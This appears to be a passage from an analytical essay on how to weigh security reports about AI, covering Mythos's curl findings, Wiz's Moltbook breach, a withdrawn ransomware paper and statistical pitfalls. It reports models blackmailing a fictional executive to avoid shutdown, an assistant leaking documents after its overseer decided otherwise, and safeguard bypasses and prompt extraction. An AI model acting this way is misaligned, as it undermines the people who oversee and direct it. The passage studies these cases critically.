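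To measure what the model contributes, researchers should change only the model and keep the surrounding system the same. Anthropic did this in two tests. In the first, it ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 reached the third of five severity levels once and never went higher, while Mythos took complete control of ten programs. In the second, the models had to turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos succeeded 181 times.

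These are the company's own figures, but the differences are far too large to be luck. They mainly concern building attacks, which Fort had tested only by asking the models to describe an approach. He concedes that Mythos may be well ahead at this. His argument is stronger for finding flaws, where Anthropic had a smaller lead, or perhaps none, over good systems built on other models.

### How the claims fared at curl

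Stenberg expected to try Mythos himself but never got access, so someone else ran it on curl for him. The report he received on 6 May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. He found the word "a little amusing" because the AI had done the confirming. After several hours' work, his team agreed with one of the five and rated it low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the last was an ordinary bug. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, he stressed that "vulnerability" in the title was singular, and he concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing".

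The result is weaker evidence against Mythos than it seems. Over the previous eight to ten months, curl's developers had fixed between 200 and 300 bugs found by other AI tools, including AISLE's, so the easier flaws were already gone when Mythos searched the code. Mozilla, which also had access to Mythos, fixed 271 defects in a single version of Firefox, according to readers' comments under Stenberg's April post. Firefox is a much larger program, but the contrast shows that results from one project can establish little about a model.

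Later scans of curl gave a fuller picture:

| Who searched curl | What they reported | Vulnerabilities curl confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos, May 2026 | 5 vulnerabilities | 1 |
| Trail of Bits, June 2026 | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 in the first week |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 |
| AISLE, over about a year | Total not published | 35 |

The June figures come from Stenberg's email *Daniel's week* (12 June 2026), which describes a security firm's review, presumably with OpenAI's models. OSS Scanner is a free service in which Anthropic searches important open-source software. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 36 of its 45 supposed vulnerabilities were real bugs with no security importance, and three weren't bugs. One was backwards, and the suggested fix would have created the flaw described in the report.

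The scanner therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, but the problem was a vulnerability in only five. Both rates are accurate, and a company or a critic could quote whichever one suited them. The curl project had also become stricter about what it counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so more than five might have qualified a year earlier.

A single report from the same scanner mattered more. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to find a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a curl user's machine. curl rated the flaw high, its first such rating since October 2023, and released the next version two weeks early to fix it. The report included a complete demonstration that others could run, and curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours. In May, Stenberg had seen no evidence that Anthropic's tools found more advanced flaws than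 their rivals. He doesn't know which model the scanner uses, so this success can't confidently be credited to Mythos.

By late 2026, curl's records showed beyond reasonable doubt that AI systems can find real flaws in software that experts have checked for decades. The project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 188 in its whole history up to May. All of the hundreds of reports it had received in recent months involved AI in some way, and reports of invented flaws had practically stopped. The reports usually included a working demonstration, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a researcher's job.

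The records are weaker evidence of what the AI did without help, because people chose the targets, ran the tools and often edited the results. When Stenberg considered the question in May, the tools were finding more flaws of familiar kinds but had not found a new kind. They sometimes found these flaws by detecting that a programmer's comment contradicted the code beside it. They are still poor at judging whether a bug is a vulnerability and how serious it is, although Stenberg adds that human reporters have the same trouble.

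## Moltbook: a security firm's evidence against a story about machine minds

Security research can also provide evidence against a claim about machine minds. In January 2026, posts on Moltbook, a new website, convinced many people that AI agents had begun to form a society of their own. Within days, the cloud-security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million agents and that anyone could post there while posing as an AI.

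### The site and the reaction to it

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, on 28 January 2026. People can read it, but only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to its owner's files and accounts. OpenClaw runs the model at set intervals, which its users call a heartbeat, and gives it text files describing its personality and tasks. To join Moltbook, an agent gets another file with directions to fetch instructions from the site regularly and follow them.

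*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that agents' accounts were soon debating their own consciousness, founding a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, declaring humanity obsolete and apparently inventing a secret language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently" and pointed out that agents were discussing how to speak privately. Within days he called the site "a dumpster fire".

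The excitement about the posts depended on two claims that the posts alone did not establish: that agents had written them without being told to, and that the agents meant what they wrote.

### What Wiz found in the database

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that a missing security setting let anyone on the internet read the site's database and change its posts. The records listed 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Nothing limited how fast someone could register new agents. The site also had no way to check that a post came from an AI, so people could submit posts they had written themselves with an ordinary web request.

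Wiz's evidence was better than the posts because it didn't depend on anything a model had written. A post about wanting privacy reads the same whether a model produced it unprompted, an owner asked for it or an owner typed it. The owner count came from registration records, and Wiz showed that outsiders could change posts by changing one itself.

Other people could check much of this. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the same hole independently, and the news site 404 Media reported it. Moltbook's team closed it in several steps, finishing about three hours after Wiz first got in touch. The Wired journalist Reece Rogers then described how he got onto the site and posted there by copying the commands that agents use.

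The owner count is harder to confirm, since Wiz deleted the data and outsiders can no longer read the database. But Moltbook's later figures also show that registrations are a poor measure of its size. By June, the site listed about 2.9 million registered agents but only about 207,000 "human-verified" ones.

Wiz sells cloud security, and its post ends by offering readers a personalised demo. Finding a security hole in a famous website is good advertising for such a company, which is a reason to check the report. O'Reilly's discovery and Moltbook's repairs both support the finding.

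But Wiz's commercial interest may have affected the wording. Its post concludes that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots", but the owner count can't establish that. Fortune (2026) quoted the line and wrote that the finding could "puncture the mythos" around the site.

### What the owner count left open

A typical owner may have had far fewer agents than the average of 88. If 16,990 people had registered one agent each, ten others running a simple script could have registered the remaining 1.48 million.

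Most registered agents had also never posted. For *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Moltbook's posts on 2 February, when the site displayed about 1.6 million agents. Only 20,894 of them, or 1.3%, had ever posted.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 106,916 Twitter accounts that owners had linked to their agents and found that all but eight had exactly one agent. The researchers conclude that there were no bot farms. That is also too strong, because one person can open many Twitter accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no description. Still, most of the surplus agents that Wiz counted had probably never posted anything.

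Owning an agent is also different from writing its posts. One owner might dictate every word, while another might suggest a topic or leave the agent alone for a week. *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares an agent to a "programmable persona" but acknowledges that some owners give theirs a lot of freedom. Unless the owner dictates the text, a language model writes it.

Luo and colleagues found a sign that models wrote many of the posts without much supervision. About 35% of the agents they studied had revealed sensitive personal information about their owners, such as their jobs, health or finances, that wasn't in the agents' public descriptions and that few owners would have typed themselves.

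### Telling people from agents by their timing

Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting autonomously from those prompted by people. An agent that wakes every four hours should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person prompts an agent at irregular times. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Perfectly regular posting scores 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1.0 as human-influenced.

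The data covered 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. The other 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify.

Li then looked for the first post on each of six popular themes. Moltbook had gone offline after the security breach and reset every agent's login, so Li also compared how common each theme was before and after the outage.

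| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall after the outage | Li's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | People |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | People |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | People |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | People |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | The site's instructions |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

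Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", partly because none of them started with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the accounts that started them had a usable score, and four classified accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones 51% of the time (0.847^4). The declines in different kinds of talk don't distinguish well between the explanations either, since talk of "my human", which Li attributes to the site's instructions, fell further than talk of consciousness, which Li attributes to people.

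Li checks the method mainly against the outage, but interprets the outage in two conflicting ways. In one passage, Li says irregular accounts returned first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, because people were running them. In another, Li says regular accounts made up an unusually high 47.9% over the first few days because they resumed before people did. With both explanations available, either result would have seemed to confirm the method.

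The dates are also unreliable. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end are 68 hours apart. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) reports a 41.7-hour gap in its own data, so probably the 44-hour figure is about right and one of the dates is wrong. A wrong date matters because the test depends on who posted in the first six hours.

An agent can also post irregularly without human help. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that on 5 February, midway through Li's study, the site changed the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted every four hours for two days and then every 30 minutes for two more would score 1.24. Li's rule would classify it as human-influenced, although it had followed its instructions exactly.

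Zerhoudi and colleagues also examined 100 of the most active agents and found that 99 had irregular timing. Many typically waited less than a minute between actions, and one performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. This shows that automated agents can have irregular timing, but it doesn't directly test Li's rule because the analysis included comments, which Li left out.

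But an automated agent isn't necessarily independent, since a person can write a script to flood a site. Li found that four accounts produced 32% of the comments in the first part of the data, posting nearly all of them on one day. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li reasonably suspects coordination, although the comments were too varied to show that one person ran all four accounts.

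Luo and colleagues needed to exclude accounts that people might be running by hand. A filter based on several signs, such as long silences and few posts overnight, flagged 8.8% of their agents. A second filter used the same 1.0 threshold as Li and flagged 20.1%, compared with Li's 54.8%. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap, because at least half of Luo's agents had posted no more than twice, too few times to measure irregularity. None of these percentages is a reliable estimate of how many Moltbook agents people controlled.

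Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin. Researchers who run their own agents could supply some. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents that its researchers scheduled to visit Moltbook every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions each in a week. Testing Li's rule on agents like these, and on accounts where people typed the posts, would show how often it is right.

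### Where the agents' ideas came from

The first consciousness post that Li identified discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought it looked like careful human writing, but language models easily produce such text. The post appears to come from an agent called Dominus, which Lewis (2026) examined in *Autoreflection*. That same night, Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. A model almost certainly wrote those comments and may well have written the post, though we can't tell from the timing whether the owner suggested the subject.

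Lewis gives a clearer example of an owner's influence. An agent called eudaemon_0 asked the others, "Do you have a private space to think?" It had also posted pairs of long comments less than a hundredth of a second apart, so software was clearly posting them. But the agent's regular job was building a security tool for communication between agents, so the subject of its question probably came from its owner's project. Someone who read only the post might think the machine wanted secrecy.

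The instructions encouraged this kind of writing too. When Lewis looked a few months later, OpenClaw's template for an agent's personality file began, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Moltbook's instructions suggested starting a discussion about life as an agent. A model that receives such text and then writes about what it is becoming may only be elaborating on the text, much as Claude apparently paraphrased its tool instructions for SpecterOps.

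Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents mostly ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist they fetched. This suggests that the people who wrote the site's instructions determined much of what looked like the agents' social behaviour.

Owners also seem to have influenced their agents without giving orders. Luo and colleagues compared 10,659 agents' posts with their owners' tweets on 43 features, including topics, mood and punctuation. They found correlations on 37, most of which remained after they removed accounts that people might have been running. The correlations were weak, with a median of 0.067, where 1 is a perfect match. But the researchers cite an estimate of only 0.10 to 0.15 for the match between one person's style on two platforms. They think agents pick up these traits from everyday work with their owners'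 messages and files.

The evidence for a society is weak even if models wrote most of the posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91% of those who started a discussion never commented in it, and that only 3.3% of the links between agents went both ways, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers more than four million posts, found some statistical patterns also seen in human forums, such as a few posts attracting most of the attention. But a site that shows popular posts to more agents could produce that pattern even if no agents formed relationships with each other.

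## Incentives, replication and how to weigh a report

The amount of testing is a poor guide to a report's strength unless readers also know what the testers compared their results with, what they published and whether anyone else has tried to repeat the tests. CrowdStrike collected 30,250 responses from DeepSeek R1 without settling its main question, while Wiz could count Moltbook's registered owners by reading one database.

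| Case | Trials | Controls | Released | Repeated by others | Claim | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecterOps: "dual Claude" | Several chats, number not given | None | Some prompts, transcripts | No | "Possible disclosure" of Claude's architecture | An established "dual-Claude architecture" (same post) |
| Weiss: "soul document" | 10 regenerations | 20 continuations past the end | The extracted text | Another user got a copy; Anthropic confirmed the source | Anthropic used the text in training | A peek into the model's "soul" (Gizmodo) |
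| Mindgard: Claude "gaslit" | 1 conversation | None | Screenshots | No | Claude doubted itself and then complied | Claude instantly falls into self-doubt (虎嗅网) |
| CrowdStrike: DeepSeek's code | 30,250 responses per model | Prompts with no added words; other companies' models | Template and wordings, but not tasks or responses | Not directly | R1 writes insecure code more often after sensitive words | DeepSeek may do it intentionally (FDD) |
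| XBOW: bug-bounty ranking | Nearly 1,060 reports | No weaker model for comparison | Totals for each outcome | Companies accepted 433 of 886 | First place in the US ranking | AI performs at the "highest level" of research (XBOW) |
| Wiz: Moltbook | 1 database | Not needed for a count | A description; Wiz deleted the data | Another researcher found the same hole | About 17,000 people owned 1.5 million agents | "Largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Wiz) |

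Most of the stronger versions of these claims attribute a mind, a motive or a general level of skill to a model, which goes beyond what the testers observed. Journalists and a research institute made some of these claims, but SpecterOps, XBOW and Wiz each made their own. When outsiders checked something, it was a text, a software flaw or a security hole. Nobody appears to have repeated a test of what a model believed, doubted or wanted.

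### The withdrawn ransomware paper

Some of the incentives behind such claims are easier to see in a case about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, the MIT Sloan School of Management released a working paper titled *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). Michael Siegel, who directs the school's cybersecurity group, and Sander Zeijlemaker were from MIT. The other two authors, Vidit Baxi and Sharavanan Raajah, worked for Safe Security, a company Baxi co-founded that sells software for managing cyber risk.

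The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 attacks. Siegel and colleagues labelled eight criminal groups "AI-enabled" and counted all of their attacks, including 815 by the largest group, LockBit, rather than looking for AI in each attack. The paper has a footnote for each group but no rule for how much AI a group must use to qualify, so a gang that once had a chatbot correct the spelling in an e-mail would count the same as one whose software picked its own victims.

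The total of 2,811 has a problem too. The paper presents it as all recorded ransomware events, but another of its tables lists ten groups' attacks by year, and the 2024 column adds up to exactly 2,811. The 539 attacks not counted as "AI-enabled" are those of two of these groups, Play and Medusa. The well-known percentage therefore appears to be the other eight groups' share of the ten groups' attacks, and it leaves out every other ransomware gang. The table's heading also describes all ten groups as "AI associated", which would make the share 100%.

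The same calculation for 2023 gives 82%, slightly more than in 2024. Siegel later said one of the paper's main points was that AI use in ransomware was increasing. This method couldn't have detected an increase, because it counts every attack by a labelled group, whether or not anyone used AI in it.

Some of the paper's examples treat ordinary automation as intelligence. The paper says LockBit's software uses AI models to choose when to strike, often at night, at weekends or on holidays, but attackers can pick those times without AI. It also describes WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, although these were worms from 2017 that spread by conventional means.

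The objections came from people who deal with such attacks for a living. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and its findings "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. He complained that it described nearly every major group as using AI but gave no evidence. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, said he had burst out laughing at the title and laughed harder at the methodology. Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, added that companies responding to real incidents still mostly found stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. He gave no count there, but the paper needed this kind of evidence from real break-ins.

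MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that an updated version was coming as fast as possible, but none appears to have followed. MIT Sloan didn't explain in the note what was wrong, so someone who had already quoted the 80% figure could reasonably have expected a small correction.

By then the 80% figure had spread. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". The journalist isn't solely to blame, because the paper's own summary states that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". The weaker claim, that the attacks came from groups that use AI, appears several pages later.

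Nothing suggests that anyone invented data, and the authors may well have believed the figure. But everyone involved had something to gain. Safe Security got a university's name on a claim that would make companies want more protection. The paper's recommendations include automated risk assessment with AI, with a footnote to a post on Safe Security's website called "How SAFE Is Transforming Cyber Risk Management". MIT's group offers memberships, and Church's article on the group's work, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, ends with an invitation to learn about them.

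MIT Sloan removed the references to the paper from that article but kept its three recommendations. If the recommendations didn't depend on the 80% figure, it was probably included more to attract attention than to support them.

The paper's faults are not evidence about attacks today. AI systems are far better at finding and exploiting flaws than they were in 2024, so a careful count could now give a high figure, though it would still have to count attacks in which somebody used AI.

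### What security firms choose to publish

A firm can also mislead readers by publishing only some of its findings, even if every report is accurate. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, examined 629 public reports on targeted attacks that security firms published between 2009 and 2018. Only 82 (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities, and only 22 made these attacks their main subject.

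The researchers attribute this to commercial incentives. Firms publish free reports largely to advertise paid ones, which charities can rarely afford. A researcher at one firm told them that an attack needs "something unique, something that hasn't been reported before" to get into a public report. Having a famous victim or a feared attacker also helps.

The 13% alone can't establish a bias, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. The better evidence concerns APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. One security firm found that 36% of the targets in an APT28 campaign belonged to civil society, and the Citizen Lab, a university research centre, found 21% in another. Yet only 15 of the firms' 57 reports on the group mentioned such targets, and two focused on them. Someone who relied on those reports would have thought that APT28 seldom targeted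 activists or journalists.

Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, whose work the study uses for comparison, so he has an interest too. The study acknowledges that independent centres have their own bias, in favour of civil society.

A preference for novelty probably has a greater effect on reports about language models. If a researcher asks Claude about a hidden partner and Claude describes none, she has nothing to publish. If she repeats another firm's test and gets the same result, her report isn't new. Bounty rules encourage people to call a finding a leak, and the market for blog posts encourages them to call it new.

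Paid reports don't necessarily solve the problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors of threat intelligence, who supply customers with indicators, the internet addresses, domains and files that attackers are using. Subscriptions at this level cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For 22 hacking groups that both vendors tracked, only 2.5% to 4.0% of indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type. The comparison included matches up to 360 days apart, which should have increased the overlap. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, one vendor listed it about a month after the other.

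Indicators that only one vendor reports may still be correct, because each vendor watches its own customers' networks and may see a different part of a group's activity. But if two vendors rarely report the same indicators, customers can't use one to check the other, and neither vendor can have seen nearly all of the group's activity.

Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used these services, most of them in the Netherlands. They usually judged a service informally, by whether it saved their analysts time, and they worried less about missing threats than the researchers had expected. The organisation that gave the team access had bought both feeds without measuring how much they overlapped.

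### The case for industry research

Security firms are still worth listening to because they can publish what an AI company would prefer to keep quiet, such as Mindgard's report that it had got past Claude's safeguards. As outsiders, they also choose different questions. No AI company had an obvious reason to test whether DeepSeek wrote worse code for Tibetans, and DeepSeek had good reason not to publish the answer. But security firms aren't fully independent, since they may need an AI company's permission to test its products or may hope to sell to it.

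Firms also work quickly. Wiz published its account of Moltbook within days of the site's launch, while people were still deciding what to make of the agents' posts. The academic studies were more thorough but came too late to inform that early debate.

Security companies see real incidents, which most academics don't. Despite his findings about bias, Maschmeyer called public threat reporting "a great and rich source of information" in an interview with Cybersecurity Dive. His co-author Lindsay had relied mainly on such reports for an earlier study of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. In the ransomware case, practitioners corrected a university's paper because they knew the criminal groups.

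Reputation is a weaker safeguard than it seems. A firm that reports a flaw in a product can expect the product's engineers to test the claim, and they will stop listening to a firm that is often wrong. Ridicule from Beaumont and Hutchins was also an effective penalty, although it came months after the paper appeared. But these penalties work only if someone can check the claim, and customers who don't compare two expensive feeds are unlikely to check a firm's remarks about a chatbot's feelings.

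Mindgard tells customers in its account of its philosophy that AI "is not human", although its use of language may give that impression. The company also dismisses much testing of "content and safety issues" as having little to do with real security threats, and promises to concentrate on problems such as stolen accounts and leaked data. The customers it describes would have little reason to care whether Claude had really felt humbled. But Mindgard cites coverage in Forbes and CSO Online on the same page as evidence of the product's value, and a story about a gaslit chatbot is more likely to get coverage than one about a stolen account. Mindgard can therefore gain from a psychological claim without losing much if the claim is wrong.

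### The AI companies' own interests

AI companies have the best access to their models, but they too publish demonstrations chosen for effect. In one experiment, models from several companies blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to shut them down. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

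It is a candid description of an old security practice. L0pht also built its attack to change minds. The attack embarrassed Microsoft, but it was real, and so were the blackmail messages. But if researchers choose a scenario because its result will shock people, they can't use it to estimate how often models behave that way. This limitation applies to both Anthropic's result and Mindgard's conversation, whatever either company's motives.

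The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) examined another such study, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant called Atlas inside a fictional version of Anthropic. Its instructions included "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Atlas found conflicting results in the safety tests of a model that the company was about to release, and e-mailed the fictional chief executive, who decided to go ahead. Atlas replied that it respected his decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it passed the evidence to a junior employee and helped her leak it.

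Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome. He thought Anthropic had an incentive to describe language models as very dangerous while presenting itself as the company best placed to handle that danger. The study's lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, replied that nobody had instructed Claude to leak anything or to coach someone else to do so. He said that even if Claude's motives were ethical, the result raised the question of who was accountable.

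Lynch and Shenk can both be right. Lynch's concern is what an agent might do with access to a company's files, and for that the behaviour matters more than the reason for it. Shenk's objection is stronger against any claim that Claude wanted to defy its maker, because its instructions included a line about doing the right thing when that was hard. An obvious control is to rerun the scenario without that line. If Atlas stopped leaking, the instruction would explain much of what looked like defiance.

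Anthropic's 14,000-word post never mentioned that the executive Claude overruled was a fictional version of Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Bureau found his name in the transcripts and put the story in its headline. If Anthropic had simply wanted to cause alarm, it would probably have publicized this detail itself. The episode also shows why transcripts are more useful than screenshots, since reporters could find something in them that the company hadn't chosen to highlight.

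AI companies, by contrast, have a reason to play down leaks and failures, because they want customers to trust their products. DeepSeek may have done this when it called an alleged leak a hallucination. A company's statement can also warn the public and advertise a model's ability at the same time, as when Anthropic said it was restricting Mythos because the model was so good at hacking.

A reader can't tell from a company's interest alone whether to adjust its claims up or down. It is more useful to check whether the company reported results that weaken its own story. Lindsey published Claude's failures in the concept-injection test along with its successes, so a reader can use his figures to argue against him. Mindgard's report contains no such figures.

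### What prevents replication

Researchers who test safeguards often withhold their prompts, usually because others could use them to do harm. That is a good reason while an attack still works, and sometimes afterwards, because a prompt that no longer works on one model may work on another. But it justifies withholding only the text of the attack. Mindgard could have published how many conversations it tried, how many failed and a rule for judging success without helping anyone build a bomb.

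Researchers might also withhold harmless test material because the test would be useless for future models if AI companies trained on it. They can still give the material to other researchers privately. CrowdStrike's 50 coding tasks seem to have been ordinary programming jobs, so it is hard to see a safety reason for withholding them from everyone.

Models also disappear or change, as when Anthropic replaced the tool that SpecterOps used. AI companies have sound reasons for this, since old models cost money to run and nobody wants a known flaw left in place for researchers' convenience. But it makes a failed replication hard to interpret. If Mindgard's conversation no longer works, the original result may have been a fluke, or Anthropic may have fixed the problem.

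A tester can plan for a company retiring a model by recording the exact version, date, settings and full text of every conversation. She can also run her controls on the same day as the main test, because they may be impossible to run later.

The problem is much smaller for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1, because anyone who has downloaded the files can keep running them. Yet nobody appears to have repeated CrowdStrike's test on R1 either, which suggests that a lack of reward hinders replication at least as much as a lack of access.

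Some evidence is in private logs, as with hCaptcha's notebook. Google is right not to publish its customers' prompts, and Wiz was right to delete what it had copied from Moltbook for much the same reason. But a company can still say that it searched its logs, how it searched and whether it found a match without violating anyone's privacy.

Licences can also keep researchers out. Bouwman and colleagues got their data only because one of them interned at an organisation that subscribed to both services. Even then, he could share only aggregate results with the rest of the team, and they had to keep the vendors' names secret, which mainly protects the vendors. Vendors restrict access partly so that attackers can't find out what defenders have detected. That is a good reason to protect current indicators, but a poor one to protect the indicators from 2013 that were also in the data.

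### A method for weighing a report

Most of the following steps require only the report and a search engine. Taking them in order saves time, because many claims fail at an early step.

1. **Identify the level of the claim.** One report often makes claims about output, mechanism and mind together, and good evidence for the first can make the others seem better supported than they are. It helps to rewrite the headline using only verbs such as "wrote" and "printed", then see what has gone missing.

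2. **Count the independent trials.** A long conversation is one trial, however many turns it has. Ten new conversations that share the same hidden instructions are ten trials of whether the model will repeat a claim, but closer to one trial of whether the claim is true. If a report gives no count, the cautious assumption is one success and an unknown number of failures.

3. **Ask what a model without the trait would have produced.** The best answer comes from a control, such as another company's model or the same model with a feature switched off. If there isn't one, a reader can still imagine a rival explanation and see whether it predicts the same text. Siegel and colleagues' example of ransomware that strikes at weekends fails here, because a person or a timer would do the same.

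4. **Look for a check outside the model.** This could be a server log, a registration record, an original document or a program that tests whether an attack worked. A second answer from the same model doesn't count, and nor does the model's verdict on its first answer. A company's confirmation helps most when it is as specific as Anthropic's was about the "soul document".

5. **Trace the claim to its first page.** Each retelling may replace a cautious verb with a stronger one, so the reader should find the original and compare the wording. The original's summary isn't always enough. In the ransomware case, "powered by" AI became "drives" in the paper's summary, then "attributed to" groups using AI in its body. Only the tables revealed that the authors had counted every attack by eight groups. If there is no original to read, as in the two months before CrowdStrike published its methods, the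 claim can wait.

The third step is the one that readers most often skip, and a little arithmetic shows how much depends on it.

### An answer that should change no one's mind

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot whether it notices its own uncertainty, and it replies, "Yes, I feel a slight hesitation before I answer." She takes this as evidence of introspection. To see how strong it is, she needs the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting this reply from a model that introspects divided by the probability of getting it from one that doesn't. Multiplying her previous odds by the ratio gives her new odds:

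new odds = old odds × P(reply | introspection) / P(reply | no introspection)

People often write about hesitation, so a model that only imitates human writing could easily produce the sentence. If it does so 60% of the time, and a model with real introspection does too, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.6, or 1. A tester who started with a 10% estimate of the chance of introspection should therefore keep it: 0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.10. A colleague who started at 90% should also stay there.

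Collecting more replies doesn't help if each has a likelihood ratio of 1, because a hundred of them have a combined ratio of 1^100, which is still 1. A moving or detailed reply isn't evidence of introspection either if a model without introspection would be just as likely to give it.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly. If the tester thinks the reply is slightly more likely with introspection (60%) than without it (50%), the ratio is 1.2 and her 10% rises to about 12%. She can do better by asking about something she controls, as Lindsey did when he injected concepts into Claude Opus 4.1. Claude answered "yes" 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without, a ratio of 2.1. That ratio is modest, but Lindsey measured it, which he could do only because he knew which conversations had the injection.

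### Four strange conversations in four thousand

Suppose 200 testers each have 20 conversations with the same chatbot, and in one conversation in a thousand it writes, for no particular reason, that it is afraid of being replaced. In 4,000 conversations, the testers should expect about four of these messages, most likely each seen by a different person.

Unlike the other 196, those four have something to write about, so a reader finds four posts by people who have never met, all honestly reporting the same fear. Nobody writes about the 3,996 conversations in which nothing happened, so the posts look like stronger corroboration than they are.

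If the tester had picked one conversation in advance and the message appeared in it, that would be strong evidence. If a chatbot with a real fear would express it in half of its conversations, the likelihood ratio would be 0.5/0.001, or 500. But the reader knows only that at least one of 200 people had a strange conversation to report. Without any fear, the chance of that across 4,000 conversations is 1 − 0.999^4,000, or about 98%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the likelihood ratio for the existence of a post is at most 1/0.98, or about 1.02.

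When CrowdStrike highlighted Tibet from among 120 wordings, its readers had to judge a result selected from many. This problem is much larger with a popular chatbot, because people hold millions of conversations with it and even a one-in-a-million oddity will keep turning up in screenshots.

The four testers could fix this with little effort. Each should treat the strange conversation as a hypothesis, leave it out of the count, and run the same opening in 20 new conversations. If the message normally appears in one conversation in a thousand, the chance of seeing it in two or more of the 20 is about 1 in 5,000. Two new appearances would therefore be good evidence that the opening makes the message much more likely. The tester should publish the result with all 20 transcripts, even if the message never appears.

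Even if the chatbot wrote the same message in 20 out of 20 runs, that would show only what it tends to write. If a model without fear would write that message just as often after the same opening, the likelihood ratio for fear would still be 1, so the result would not be evidence for or against fear.
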